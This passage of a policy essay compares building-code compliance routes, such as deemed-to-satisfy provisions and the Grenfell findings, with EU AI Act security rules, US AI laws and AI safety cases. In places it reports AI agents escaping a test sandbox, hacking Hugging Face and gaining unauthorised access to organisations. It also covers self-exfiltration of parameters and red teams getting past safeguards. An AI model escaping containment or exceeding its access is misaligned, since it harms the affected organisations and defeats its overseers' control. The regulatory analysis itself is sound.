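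English law offers the weakest protection. Under section 7 of the Building Act 1984, in *Part I Building Regulations*, departing from an Approved Document doesn't in itself make anyone liable. In court, however, a departure may count as "tending to establish liability", and proof that the builder followed the document may count as "tending to negative liability". The document must be one that ministers approved for the provision in dispute, so a builder accused of breaching a fire safety requirement can't rely on having followed the energy efficiency guidance.

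A prosecutor could therefore bring evidence that the 30-minute doors were inadequate, the builder could cite the guidance in reply, and the court would weigh the two. As the Grenfell Tower Inquiry put it, "compliance with the Approved Documents does not ensure compliance with the Regulations". If the builder lost, the court could fine them, and the council could make the owner remove or alter the doors. The guidance gives a builder weaker protection than the EU's presumption of conformity, under which anyone who follows a recognised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

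### Guidance mistaken for law at Grenfell Tower

In principle, English designers always had a reason to check whether a wall would resist fire, as well as whether it followed the guidance. The inquiry found that people in the industry had instead treated Approved Document B as the definitive statement of the law. The inquiry did not criticise the use of functional requirements in itself.

The evidence about the tower suggests that some of those involved had also stopped paying attention to the guidance itself. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, most of the witnesses who discussed the design either believed that the team had taken the linear route or did not know which route it had taken. Yet the insulation boards, made by Celotex and Kingspan, did not comply with the guidance on combustible materials in tall buildings, and the inquiry found that they contributed to the spread of the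 fire. The designers relied on the guidance to settle whether the wall was acceptable, but nobody made sure that the wall followed it, so Grenfell Tower is a poor example of guidance failing a team that followed it faithfully.

The inquiry recommended that each section of the revised guidance include "a clear warning" that the legal requirements are in the Building Regulations and that following the guidance will not necessarily satisfy them. The UK government's *Progress report May 2026* (2026) lists this as recommendation 6 and schedules the next steps for 2027.

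The government accepted the recommendation in full but had not finished implementing it two years after the inquiry's report. The UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026) lists the warning as in progress and links it to a wider revision of the guidance. The Building Safety Regulator's consultation on Approved Document B closed on 1 July 2026 with more than 500 responses, and the government expects the resulting recommendations by March 2027. The consultation listed five of the inquiry's recommendations that the regulator was helping to answer, and the warning was not one of them. The target date for the proposed changes to the guidance is 2 September 2029, more than 12 years after the fire.

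A warning in every section would leave no excuse for thinking the guidance is the law. But it would probably be less help in finding the cases where the guidance fails, because it would appear beside sound and unsound instructions alike. A specific limit is more useful. Under the proposed 11-metre threshold, the designer of a 12-metre timber building could see at once that they cannot rely on the guidance alone.

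### What an error costs

Stronger legal protection for a deemed-to-satisfy solution leads more builders to use it and gives them less reason to check it themselves. An error in the solution then spreads to more buildings before anyone finds it.

Using a single recipe for many buildings changes the risk, as an invented example shows. Suppose that designers work separately on 1,000 apartment blocks, and each design has a 2 per cent chance of containing a serious flaw. On average, 20 blocks will be flawed, and the number will usually fall between 11 and 29. If all 1,000 blocks follow a single recipe with the same 2 per cent chance of a flaw, the average is still 20, but there is a 98 per cent chance that none of the blocks has the flaw and a 2 per cent chance that all of them do.

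A deemed-to-satisfy solution can undergo far more testing than the design of one building, so its chance of a serious flaw should be lower. At 0.5 per cent, the average number of flawed blocks falls from 20 to five, which is a strong argument for using such a solution. But there is still a 1 in 200 chance that all 1,000 blocks are flawed, and no country has enough builders to repair them all at once. Whether the lower average is worth that chance depends largely on how quickly someone would discover the flaw and whether the authorities know which buildings share it.

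England's cladding repairs give some idea of how much remedial work faulty guidance can lead to. At the end of July 2026, officials were monitoring 4,697 residential buildings over 11 metres tall with unsafe cladding, according to the summary of the UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026). Repairs had begun on 54 per cent of them and finished on 39 per cent, nine years after the Grenfell Tower fire. The government estimates that these buildings make up 64 to 81 per cent of those that will eventually enter its repair programmes, which implies a total of roughly 5,800 to 7,300. The figures don't separate walls that followed the guidance from walls that ignored it, so faulty guidance can account for only some of these repairs.

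England also shows that prescriptive guidance can become dominant without strong legal protection. The Approved Documents were only evidence of compliance, yet designers relied on them as heavily as if the law had required it, apparently because they were convenient. The weak protection did shift responsibility for mistakes to builders, since a builder who followed bad guidance could still have broken the law. That risk should have made builders more careful, but it had little effect on those who didn't know that the guidance and the law were different.

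A regulator who wants recipes to remain popular can limit the damage by writing them more narrowly. The Building Safety Regulator now proposes to remove what it calls deemed-to-satisfy provisions for external walls and cavities, meaning passages that accept a named material or product. It would replace those for external walls with required classes of fire performance. A required class is still a deemed-to-satisfy provision in the wider sense of the term, since a designer can look it up and comply without analysing the fire. But each product would have to be tested to get its class, and could no longer qualify merely because it belonged to a familiar type.

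### Requirements with no recipe

The Australian Building Codes Board has not written a deemed-to-satisfy provision for every performance requirement. For years, it had none for weatherproofing the external walls of apartment blocks and offices. The 2019 edition of its code required these walls to keep water out, but designers had to prove each type of wall by a test or other evidence, even if many similar walls had already been built. The 2022 edition added deemed-to-satisfy provisions for some common types, such as masonry.

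A gap of this kind costs money, especially for small projects that can't spread the cost over many buildings. Leaving one can still be the right choice when buildings differ too much for a single instruction to suit them all. The Grenfell inquiry took this view of two important calculations for tall blocks: how fast a fire will probably spread and how long everyone, including disabled residents, will need to get out. It advised against putting acceptable figures into Approved Document B because "each building is different", and recommended that the guidance include an instruction for designers to have a qualified fire engineer do the calculations.

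Australian designers can see these gaps because the code has a requirement with no matching provision. English designers have had more trouble telling where their guidance stops applying, which covers only common building situations. In 2022, the government said in a published FAQ that "tall, large or complex" buildings with combustible structures were outside the scope of Approved Document B. It did not define "tall", and four years later the Building Safety Regulator proposed the 11-metre limit to settle the point.

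## Listed safeguards and permitted alternatives in AI rules

The EU's AI Act lets developers either follow published measures or prove that something else works, much as the Sydney designer can. The first paragraph of Article 55 sets the requirements for general-purpose models with systemic risk. A company that puts such a model on the market must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. The word "adequate" is as open to interpretation here as "adequately" is in the English rule on walls.

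Few companies have to meet these requirements. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's Safety and Security chapter assumed that 5 to 15 companies would be covered, though they warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models. A list of approved AI safeguards would save far less design work than a specification for walls, because the specification is used on thousands of buildings and the list would serve only a dozen or so developers. Much of the list's value would come from giving the regulator something definite to check.

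### Three ways to comply with Article 55

Article 55(2) lets a company rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once a standard exists, a company can comply with it instead. A company that does neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. This route corresponds to an alternative solution in building law, which the local council assesses.

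A harmonised standard gives a company more legal protection than the Code of Practice does. Suppose hackers copy a model's parameters from a company that had followed every published security measure. If the measures came from a harmonised standard, the law would presume that the company's security was adequate, so far as the standard covered the matter, and the Commission would need evidence to the contrary. If they came from the Code, the company could offer its adherence as evidence, but no presumption would apply. The Code's objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". A developer who follows the Code is therefore in a similar position to an English builder who follows an Approved Document, and has much less protection than a New Zealand builder, whose council has to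 accept an acceptable solution.

The Commission could give the Code general validity throughout the EU by a formal legal act. Even then, the law firm Covington (2025) explained, following the Code would be a way to demonstrate compliance but would not create a presumption of conformity.

Signing still has practical advantages. In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) undertook to focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code, and it may reduce a signatory's fine because of commitments it has carried out. A company that opts out of a chapter can't rely on that chapter to help demonstrate compliance. Companies that don't sign have to report their measures to the AI Office and explain why these are enough. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing their measures with those in the Code. It also warns that they may receive more requests for information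 and model access.

The gap analysis gives the Code some influence even over companies that rejected it. Canadian law requires an alternative design to perform at least as well as the listed solution. The EU has no such rule for AI, but a developer whose own comparison with the Code showed large gaps would be expected to explain them in detail.

The EU does not appear to have published a harmonised standard for general-purpose models by early December 2026. The Commission's original request to the standards bodies, in 2023, concerned high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more transparency in how these bodies develop AI standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

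European standards take six years on average to develop, and the Commission wants to cut this to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). At that average pace, a standard for frontier models published in December 2026 would have been started in December 2020, before any company had written a safety framework. If standards come too late or are unsatisfactory, the Commission can adopt common specifications. For now, a developer has to choose between the Code and its own alternative.

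### Two entries from the Code's security list

The European Commission's Code makes "adequate" cybersecurity more specific in stages. Measure 6.1 requires each company to define a Security Goal, which names the attackers its security must withstand. These must include insiders and a criminal or other non-state group roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals. The group starts with major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company, and spends several months and up to €1 million on the attack. Measure 6.2 requires security that meets the goal, and Appendix 4 lists 25 objectives with a measure for each.

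One of the most precise entries covers stored copies of a model that the company has not released for download. Its objective is to prevent unauthorised access to the parameters in storage or in transit. The listed measure is encryption with "at least 256-bit security", with the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that protects them from the rest of the computer. The chip matters because stealing a 256-bit key is easier than guessing it from about 10⁷⁷ possibilities. An inspector can check both the encryption and the location of the keys, as a council officer can check the fire rating of a wall. The entry is still somewhat loose, because it requires the company to encrypt the parameters "always" but also "as appropriate".

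Suppose a developer keeps its keys in a hardware security module instead, a separate device that can serve many computers. Measure 6.2 allows this departure from the listed measure if the device achieves the same objective, and Measure 7.3 requires the developer to justify the change in its Model Report, the document it gives the AI Office about the model and its risks. The developer has to show that the device keeps thieves away from the stored parameters, but not that it is as good as the chip, so the test is closer to New Zealand's than to Canada's.

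A much looser entry is meant to reduce the risk that someone extracts the parameters through software that has access to them while the model is running. The listed measure is to harden the software's interfaces "using methods such as output rate limiting", which caps how much data can leave. The Code does not set the cap, so limits that give very different protection would fit the listed measure. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If a thief could use the whole allowance without anyone noticing, the theft would take 100 days under a cap of 10 gigabytes a day and 1,000 days under a cap of one gigabyte a day. The longer delay might outlast the model's value, but the shorter one probably wouldn't.

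A developer might instead run an unreleased model only on machines with no outside connection. That arguably departs from the listed measure, since there would be no outside interface to harden, but it should achieve the objective more completely. The developer would still have to explain the alternative in the Model Report.

The objectives do not specify a level of performance. Nobody can guarantee the "prevention" of unauthorised access, and almost any precaution achieves some "reduction" in risk. The Security Goal sets a level by requiring measures good enough to stop the ten professionals with their €1 million.

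Appendix 4 is also weaker than a deemed-to-satisfy provision. The Code requires security that meets the goal, "including" the listed measures, and its glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum. The listed measures, or their permitted substitutes, are therefore the least a company must do. A company that has adopted all 25 measures but could still lose its model to a €1 million operation has not complied. In contrast, an Australian builder who follows a deemed-to-satisfy provision has met the requirement.

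The timing also differs from building law. A building authority normally decides whether to accept an unusual wall before the builder puts it up. A developer only has to give the AI Office its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, and can sometimes deliver the full version up to 15 business days later. The developer doesn't have to wait for approval, so the AI Office may not object to a substitute safeguard until people are already using the model.

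A recital provides that methods which achieve equal or superior results more efficiently deserve consideration for wider adoption. An alternative could therefore later become a listed measure, although the Code contains no procedure for this.

The chapter does contain one clear deemed-to-satisfy provision, but it concerns the company's management structure. Measure 8.1 requires a company to define who is responsible for managing systemic risks, and the measure "is presumed to be fulfilled" if the company follows a list, as appropriate for its risks:

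- A board committee or independent body oversees risk management.
- The executives who run research or products manage the risks that their work creates.
- An executive with no responsibility for that work supports and monitors risk management.
- An internal auditor or similar person reports to the board on whether the arrangements are adequate.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provides a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. The presumption of compliance covers only that measure, so a company that satisfies it could still fall short of the Act. It is also easier to specify how a company should assign responsibilities than how it should make a model safe, and a company could follow the checklist fully while its filters failed.

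### Why misuse and loss of control have no list

Measure 5.1 of the Code covers safeguards against harmful behaviour by the model or its users. They must be "appropriate", which includes being robust enough against people who try to get around them, such as by wording requests cleverly or retraining the model. The Code gives eight examples of safeguards, including removing dangerous material from the training data, filtering the model's outputs, training the model to refuse some requests, and allowing only vetted users access.

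A developer doesn't have to use any of these safeguards. It has to describe the ones it did use, how they satisfy Measure 5.1, and their limitations. If it has no output filter, it doesn't have to explain in the Model Report what else achieves the filter's objective, because the Code doesn't give an objective for the filter. The AI Office has to assess the whole set of safeguards against misuse, whereas for encryption it can start by checking whether the developer followed the list.

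One likely reason is that security engineers had been using encryption, software updates and background checks for decades before frontier models existed, and encrypting a model's files protects them just as well when the model becomes more capable. Safeguards against misuse work on the model's behaviour, which can change with every new version, so drafters of a list would have to decide which results from older models still applied.

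Theft is also an easier threat to define. A company can tell an authorised copy of the parameters from an unauthorised one, but a question about viruses may come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack. The Code addresses this difficulty in a recital on reducing biological risks without unduly restricting beneficial biomedical work. A filter strict enough to stop every dangerous request would probably block many harmless ones, so drafters would need to decide how much useful work to block.

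In loss-of-control scenarios, the model itself may undermine the safeguard. The Code requires developers to report the limitations of their safety measures. One limitation it gives as an example is that training a model on instances of bad behaviour may make future bad behaviour harder to recognise. It describes defences against models that subvert their own safeguards as "emerging". These techniques have little of the track record that a deemed-to-satisfy solution needs.

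Politics probably mattered as well. More than 1,400 participants helped draft the Code, according to the European Commission, and companies had to be willing to sign it voluntarily. The chairs of the Safety and Security chapter wrote that the work had required "difficult trade-offs". But politics doesn't explain why the Code kept the security list and included no equivalent for misuse, so the technical reasons are more convincing.

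Security and loss of control overlap, however. Appendix 4 lists sandboxes, which isolate a model from other systems, as protection against a model copying its own parameters to the outside. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agent targeted another company's systems rather than its own parameters, but a sandbox has to stop both. The Code names virtual machines as one kind of sandbox and does not specify how strong the isolation must be. The value of at least one measure in Appendix 4 therefore depends on how capable the model is, and the same dependence makes it difficult to write a list of safeguards against misuse.

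### xAI and the alternative route

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It must therefore demonstrate compliance with the Act's transparency and copyright obligations through alternative adequate means, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Those obligations are in Article 53, which offers the same three routes as Article 55. On safety and security, xAI relies on the Code just as OpenAI and Google do.

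The transparency chapter provides a form for developers to document their models. xAI could instead keep the same information in its own format and show the AI Office where each item required by the Act appears. This should be fairly easy to judge, because the Act lists what the documentation must contain. For copyright, the law requires a policy for complying with EU rules, and xAI would have to show that its policy works without the Code's measures. The Commission does not appear to have published an assessment of either alternative.

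xAI is therefore a real example of the alternative route, but it can't show how the Commission would judge an alternative set of safeguards against theft or misuse. Meta might be a better test. It is not among the 21 companies that the Commission lists as signatories of the full Code, and if it offers a model with systemic risk in the EU, it has to use alternative means for Article 55 as well. The Commission would then have to decide what "adequate" means without being able to ask whether Meta had kept to the Code. That decision could tell other developers more about the legal minimum than any number of Model Reports from signatories, provided that the Commission published its reasons.

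### Enforcement since 2 August 2026

The Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, require safeguards, restrict or recall models, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if these fail.

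The AI Office used those powers within weeks. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions on Article 55 for companies whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission mainly wanted to know how developers stop people or AI from stealing their models. It was also interested in outside evaluators' access to models and in how companies monitor use after release, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

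The incidents of that summer sharpened the Commission's tone. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told journalists that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the attack on Hugging Face and a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Bot Mutiny, retelling a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and that legal experts dispute whether the Act covers the incidents.

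*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked both companies how many incidents took place, where the EU was affected and what they have changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These accounts describe questions and warnings, including the threat of a recall, but none reports that the Commission has fined a developer or recalled a model.

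OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the full Code but still faced close questioning after something went wrong. This is consistent with the Code's status as evidence that the Commission can weigh against other evidence. The questions don't show whether either company broke the Code, or followed it and still fell short of Article 55. The second would matter more to other developers, because it would mean that the listed measures were not enough.

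Some observers doubt that the AI Office has a firm enough standard to enforce. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that companies still partly define what compliance and safety mean, and don't have to disclose these definitions as choices. Lena proposes a public classification that would show these choices without dictating them. This would help most under Measure 5.1, which leaves developers the most choice. In security, the Code already requires a company to disclose one kind of choice whenever it departs from the list.

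### RAND's security levels and American law

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American policy institute RAND, took a more graduated approach to theft. It defined five security levels by the strongest attackers that a developer could probably stop. Level 1 covers amateurs, and level 2 covers professionals who make a modest effort. Level 3 covers organised criminals and insiders, level 4 the standard operations of leading state hacking groups, and level 5 the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

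Each of RAND's levels is a performance requirement because it specifies an outcome, and the report also recommends security measures for reaching it. Neither the levels nor the measures have legal force unless a law, contract or company policy adopts them. The outside attackers in the EU Code closely match those in RAND's level 3. Covington reports that a draft of the Code would also have committed signatories to research and introduce stricter security in line with level 4, but the drafters removed this commitment. A signatory must still describe how far its security follows relevant standards or guidance, and the Code names RAND's report as an example.

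California's Senate Bill 53 has no equivalent of Appendix 4. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that covers ten topics, including how they protect unreleased parameters. If a company promises 256-bit encryption and then stores its parameters unencrypted, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. But a company that describes weak protection and provides it may well have complied. The law defines catastrophic risk, with thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but the definition only determines what the framework must discuss.

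The Californian law contains a small deemed-to-satisfy provision for reporting incidents. State officials may designate a federal rule or guidance document as equivalent, and a developer that declares that it intends to follow that document then counts as complying with the state's reporting requirements to that extent. The law has no similar provision for safeguards. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates recognised standards, but following one gives the developer no legal protection.

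New York came closer to setting an outcome. The version of its RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Unreasonable" would have been as hard to interpret as "adequate", but the rule would have applied regardless of what the company's own plan contained. Amendments agreed with the governor removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. From 1 January 2027, it will mainly require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

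A safe harbour protects a company from liability if the company meets stated conditions. It resembles a deemed-to-satisfy provision with a defined legal reward. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, contains one. The Act prohibits a few intentional uses of AI, such as designing a system to encourage suicide. A company can defend itself if it discovered the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with guidance on generative AI from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, or with another recognised risk framework. Even here, the guidance mostly sets out a process for managing risk. The Act's prohibitions also have little to do with the theft of model parameters or with biological weapons.

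Other American proposals would reward certification or disclosure. California's Senate Bill 813, which stalled in 2025, would have let state-licensed private organisations certify AI models and given the developers of those models a defence in some injury lawsuits. The federal RISE Act, a bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the same year, would protect developers from some claims when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their products. In return, developers would have to publish documents describing the model and its intended behaviour, but a developer with weak safeguards could still qualify by describing them accurately.

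A newer federal bill, proposed by Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner in September 2026, would create a permanent AI Safety Board, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. A board with technical staff could keep a list of safeguards up to date more easily than a legislature could, if Congress gave it that task.

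The table compares these regimes with the Australian building code and leaves out bills that have not become law. It separates the EU's rules on security from those on misuse and loss of control.

| Regime | Required outcome | Listed measures | Alternatives | Effect of following the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian building code | Yes | Yes, for most requirements | Yes, with evidence | Counts as compliance |
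| EU: security | Yes, adequate protection | Yes, 25 minimum measures in the Code | Yes, with a justification in the Model Report | Evidence of compliance |
| EU: misuse and loss of control | Yes, but the company sets the criteria for acceptable risk | No, only examples | Any appropriate safeguard | No list to follow |
| RAND's security levels | Yes, defined by attacker, but voluntary | Yes, for each level | Yes, since nothing is binding | No legal effect |
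| California's SB 53 | No | No | The developer chooses its own safeguards | None for safeguards; possible for incident reporting |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | The developer chooses its own safeguards | No list to follow |
| Texas's AI law | Only bans on certain intentional uses | Yes, federal guidance on managing risk | Yes, another recognised framework | Can support a legal defence |

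## Proving that an alternative solution works

A developer that departs from a listed measure, or has no list to follow, must show that its own safeguards work. Building designers have faced the same task for decades. Australia's performance-based code of 1996 had no compulsory procedure for assessing what it then called alternative solutions, according to the Australian Building Codes Board's *Process for the development of Performance Solutions* (2020). By 2002, fire services, building surveyors and fire engineers were complaining to governments about how designers justified their fire safety solutions. The board responded with seminars and voluntary guidelines. In 2018, after several prominent building failures, a review criticised the lack of adequate processes and documentation. The 2022 code makes a four-step process compulsory.

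### Agreeing the brief

Suppose an architect wants the corridor between the flats and the staircase to be longer than the deemed-to-satisfy provisions allow, and offers extra smoke detectors to compensate. The Australian Building Codes Board's *Performance Solution Process Handbook* (2024) explains how to justify such a design. The designer starts with the provision the corridor doesn't meet and finds the performance requirements behind it, then searches the rest of the code for other requirements the change affects. A designer who considered only the longer walk to the exit could miss that the corridor may also change how smoke collects and how far firefighters have to drag their hoses.

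The designer then writes a brief with the owner, builder, engineers, approving authority and other stakeholders, often including the fire service. The brief describes the building and the proposal, lists the requirements and names who will supply each piece of evidence. It also contains the acceptance criteria, the results the design must achieve to pass. Where a performance requirement has no number, the handbook suggests asking what the designer needs to demonstrate, whether it can be measured, and what level is acceptable. For the corridor, the measure could be the time before smoke makes it dangerous, and the acceptable level could be that every resident reaches the staircase before then.

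The approving authority has to agree to the criteria at this stage. Otherwise, according to the handbook, it will reject the finished design. But it must not help design the solution, because it would later be assessing its own work.

### Four kinds of evidence

Only after the brief is agreed does the analysis begin. The code accepts four kinds of evidence, and a designer can combine them:

- Evidence of suitability is documentation that a product or design does what the requirement needs, such as a laboratory report on the smoke detectors.
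- A verification method may come from the code or be another that the authority accepts, such as a computer model of smoke in the corridor.
- Expert judgement comes from someone with relevant qualifications and experience, who might estimate how quickly sleeping residents respond to an alarm. A group of experts can also try to reach a consensus.
- Comparison measures the design against one that follows the deemed-to-satisfy provisions.

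The corridor could need all of the first three. The laboratory report shows when the alarm will sound, the smoke model shows how long people have to get out, and the expert judges how people will behave, which neither covers. The weakest of the three may determine the result, even if the others are excellent.

### An evacuation calculation

Fire engineers often compare the time people have to escape with the time they need. Suppose the smoke model shows that the corridor stays survivable for 8 minutes after the fire starts. The detectors take 1.5 minutes to raise the alarm, residents take 2 minutes to react, and the walk to the staircase takes 2.5 minutes. Residents need 6 minutes in total, so the design passes with 2 minutes to spare.

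If residents take 5 minutes to react, the total is 1.5 + 5 + 2.5 = 9 minutes and the design fails, even though the building, the fire and the detectors are the same. The result depends on whether the designer chooses a reaction time above or below 4 minutes.

A designer could defend either figure in good faith. Two minutes might be reasonable for people who are awake and dressed, and five for a family asleep with the bedroom doors shut. But a designer who already knows that anything over four minutes will rule out the design may find the studies with shorter times more convincing. This bias is much weaker if everyone agrees on the reaction time in the brief, before they know the result.

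The acceptance criterion matters as much as the inputs. If the brief requires the available time to be at least 1.25 times the time people need, the original design passes, because it has to provide only 7.5 minutes (6 × 1.25). At 1.5 times, it would have to provide 9 minutes and would fail. The phrase "to the degree necessary" doesn't specify which multiple to use.

The handbook recommends several ways to test how much a result depends on its assumptions. A sensitivity study changes one or more inputs, as the longer reaction time did. A redundancy study tests for single points of failure. If the nearest detector is broken and the next one takes 4 minutes to respond, the total rises from 6 to 8.5 minutes and the design fails. The brief should specify which of these studies the designer will carry out, since a designer who chose afterwards could leave out one that the design would fail.

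These calculations are deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same answer. They don't show how likely the inputs are. A probabilistic analysis might account for some residents reacting much more slowly than others. Suppose that 1 in 100 takes more than 4 minutes and that 50 people live on the floor. If they react independently, the chance that all of them leave in time is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent. In roughly two fires out of five, at least one person would still be in the corridor when it became dangerous, even though the typical resident had two minutes to spare. The real figure would differ because families wake each other, but a calculation based on the typical resident would not show this risk. The handbook notes that engineers mostly use deterministic methods because probabilistic ones need statistics that are often unavailable.

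The agreed brief is an incomplete safeguard because the handbook allows the parties to review the agreed method of analysis if the results miss the acceptance criteria. A review is sometimes sensible, since the first model may have been too crude, but it also gives the designer a second chance to argue for a two-minute reaction time when everyone knows what depends on it. Recording the first result and the reason for the change would at least let a later reader judge whether the revision was honest.

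The final report lists the requirements, methods and results, confirms that the design meets the requirements, and sets out any conditions and limits. For the corridor, the conditions might be that the owner tests the detectors every year and keeps the corridor clear. An important limit would be that the calculation assumes residents can walk unaided, so a later owner couldn't turn the building into a nursing home and rely on the same report. The handbook expects owners to consult the report when they alter the building, even if that is long after it was written.

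### A test that can miss its requirement

An agreed test method is of little use if it measures the wrong thing. England's full-scale cladding test, BS 8414, is a verification method in the Australian sense. Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 25* recounts how officials amended the guidance so that passing the test became a recognised way to use combustible materials on high-rise buildings.

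The test simulates a fire that breaks out through a window or starts outside the building. BR 135, *Fire performance of external thermal insulation for walls of multistorey buildings*, contains the criteria for judging it. Testers fix the complete cladding system to a masonry wall at least 8 metres high, with a narrower wing at right angles, and light a fire in a chamber at the bottom. The fuel is usually a stack of timber that releases about 4,500 megajoules over 30 minutes. Sensors measure the temperature 2 metres and 5 metres above the chamber's opening.

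Timing starts when an external sensor at the lower level records a rise of at least 200°C that lasts for 30 seconds. The wall fails if any sensor at the upper level, outside or inside the cladding, records a rise of more than 600°C for at least 30 seconds within the next 15 minutes. BR 135 sets no failure criteria for mechanical performance, so a system can pass even if burning panels fall off the wall. The testers have to record any falling panels, and whoever specifies the cladding should take them into account.

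A wall could therefore pass if the fire reached the upper sensors after 16 minutes instead of 14, provided the test ran its full course. Requirement B4(1) sets no 15-minute threshold, and people on the twentieth floor may need far longer than that to leave. The BR 135 criteria are the same for a 20-metre building and a 100-metre one, although height matters under B4(1).

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that a wall could meet the BR 135 criteria after a BS 8414 test and still breach the functional requirement. It also concluded that the tower's own walls did not adequately resist the spread of fire, but most witnesses who discussed the design did not think the team had relied on such a test, so the tower is not an example of this problem.

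The test also leaves out some features of real walls. According to BSI's *Fire performance of external cladding systems*, the standard excludes the performance of glazed window openings and the detailing around them. A doctoral study at the University of Central Lancashire, *Development of a Fire Safety Assessment Test for External Cladding Systems*, compiled a database of BS 8414 tests and found that some systems were built in ways that nobody would use on a real building. It also questioned the position of the sensors relative to the fuel. Even a well-run test covers only the system on the rig. A thicker layer of insulation or a different panel makes it a different system, and BR 135 warns designers to check that the classification applies to the wall they intend to build.

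Regulators could tighten the criteria, for instance by failing any wall that drops burning debris. But a test always measures a substitute for the requirement, and the two will still differ somewhat. A designer whose wall passes the test should therefore still have to explain why passing is enough for this building.

### Safety cases for AI

In AI, that explanation has to come from a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice began formally in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965 and has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

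Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts and sketch one for an AI model. The parts correspond closely to those of an Australian Performance Solution:

| Part | The longer corridor | The AI model in Buhl and colleagues' sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | An apartment block with working detectors and residents who can walk unaided | A model that anyone with a free account can use online |
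| Objective | Everyone reaches the staircase while the corridor is survivable | A chance below 1 in 10 million a year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people |
| Argument | Residents have eight minutes and need six | The model isn't capable enough to cause such an event |
| Evidence | Detector tests, a smoke model and estimates of reaction time | Capability tests, expert advice and reports from outside testers |

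The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims that together imply it. For the model in the sketch, the developer would claim that it had identified the capabilities that could lead to a catastrophe, that it had set a low enough limit for each, and that the model stayed below every limit. Each claim needs its own evidence. A reviewer can challenge the argument by finding a capability the developer missed, or challenge the evidence by showing that the tests were too easy.

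The objective in the sketch is about three times looser than the upper limit in the unused Australian draft for fires that expose 1,000 people, so it is not outlandish by the standards of building safety. But the evidence is nowhere near enough to measure whether a developer meets it. A developer would need about 30 million years without a disaster, added up across all models, to be 95 per cent confident of meeting the objective from the record alone, so the argument has to rest almost entirely on the capability tests.

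Buhl and colleagues call this an inability argument, meaning that the model can't cause the harm even if someone tries to make it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also treats poor results on tasks related to a dangerous ability as evidence that the model lacks it. The argument fails once a model does well on those tasks. The developer then has to argue that safeguards will prevent the ability from causing harm, that the model reliably won't use it, or that other trusted AI systems have checked the model. The methods for these arguments are less established, and developers need them just when models are more dangerous.

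### A worked argument about safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could make such an argument for a model that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team, whose members earn rewards for getting past the safeguards, then tries to get the model to answer them. The developer records how long each member takes and adds time for the account bans a real attacker would face.

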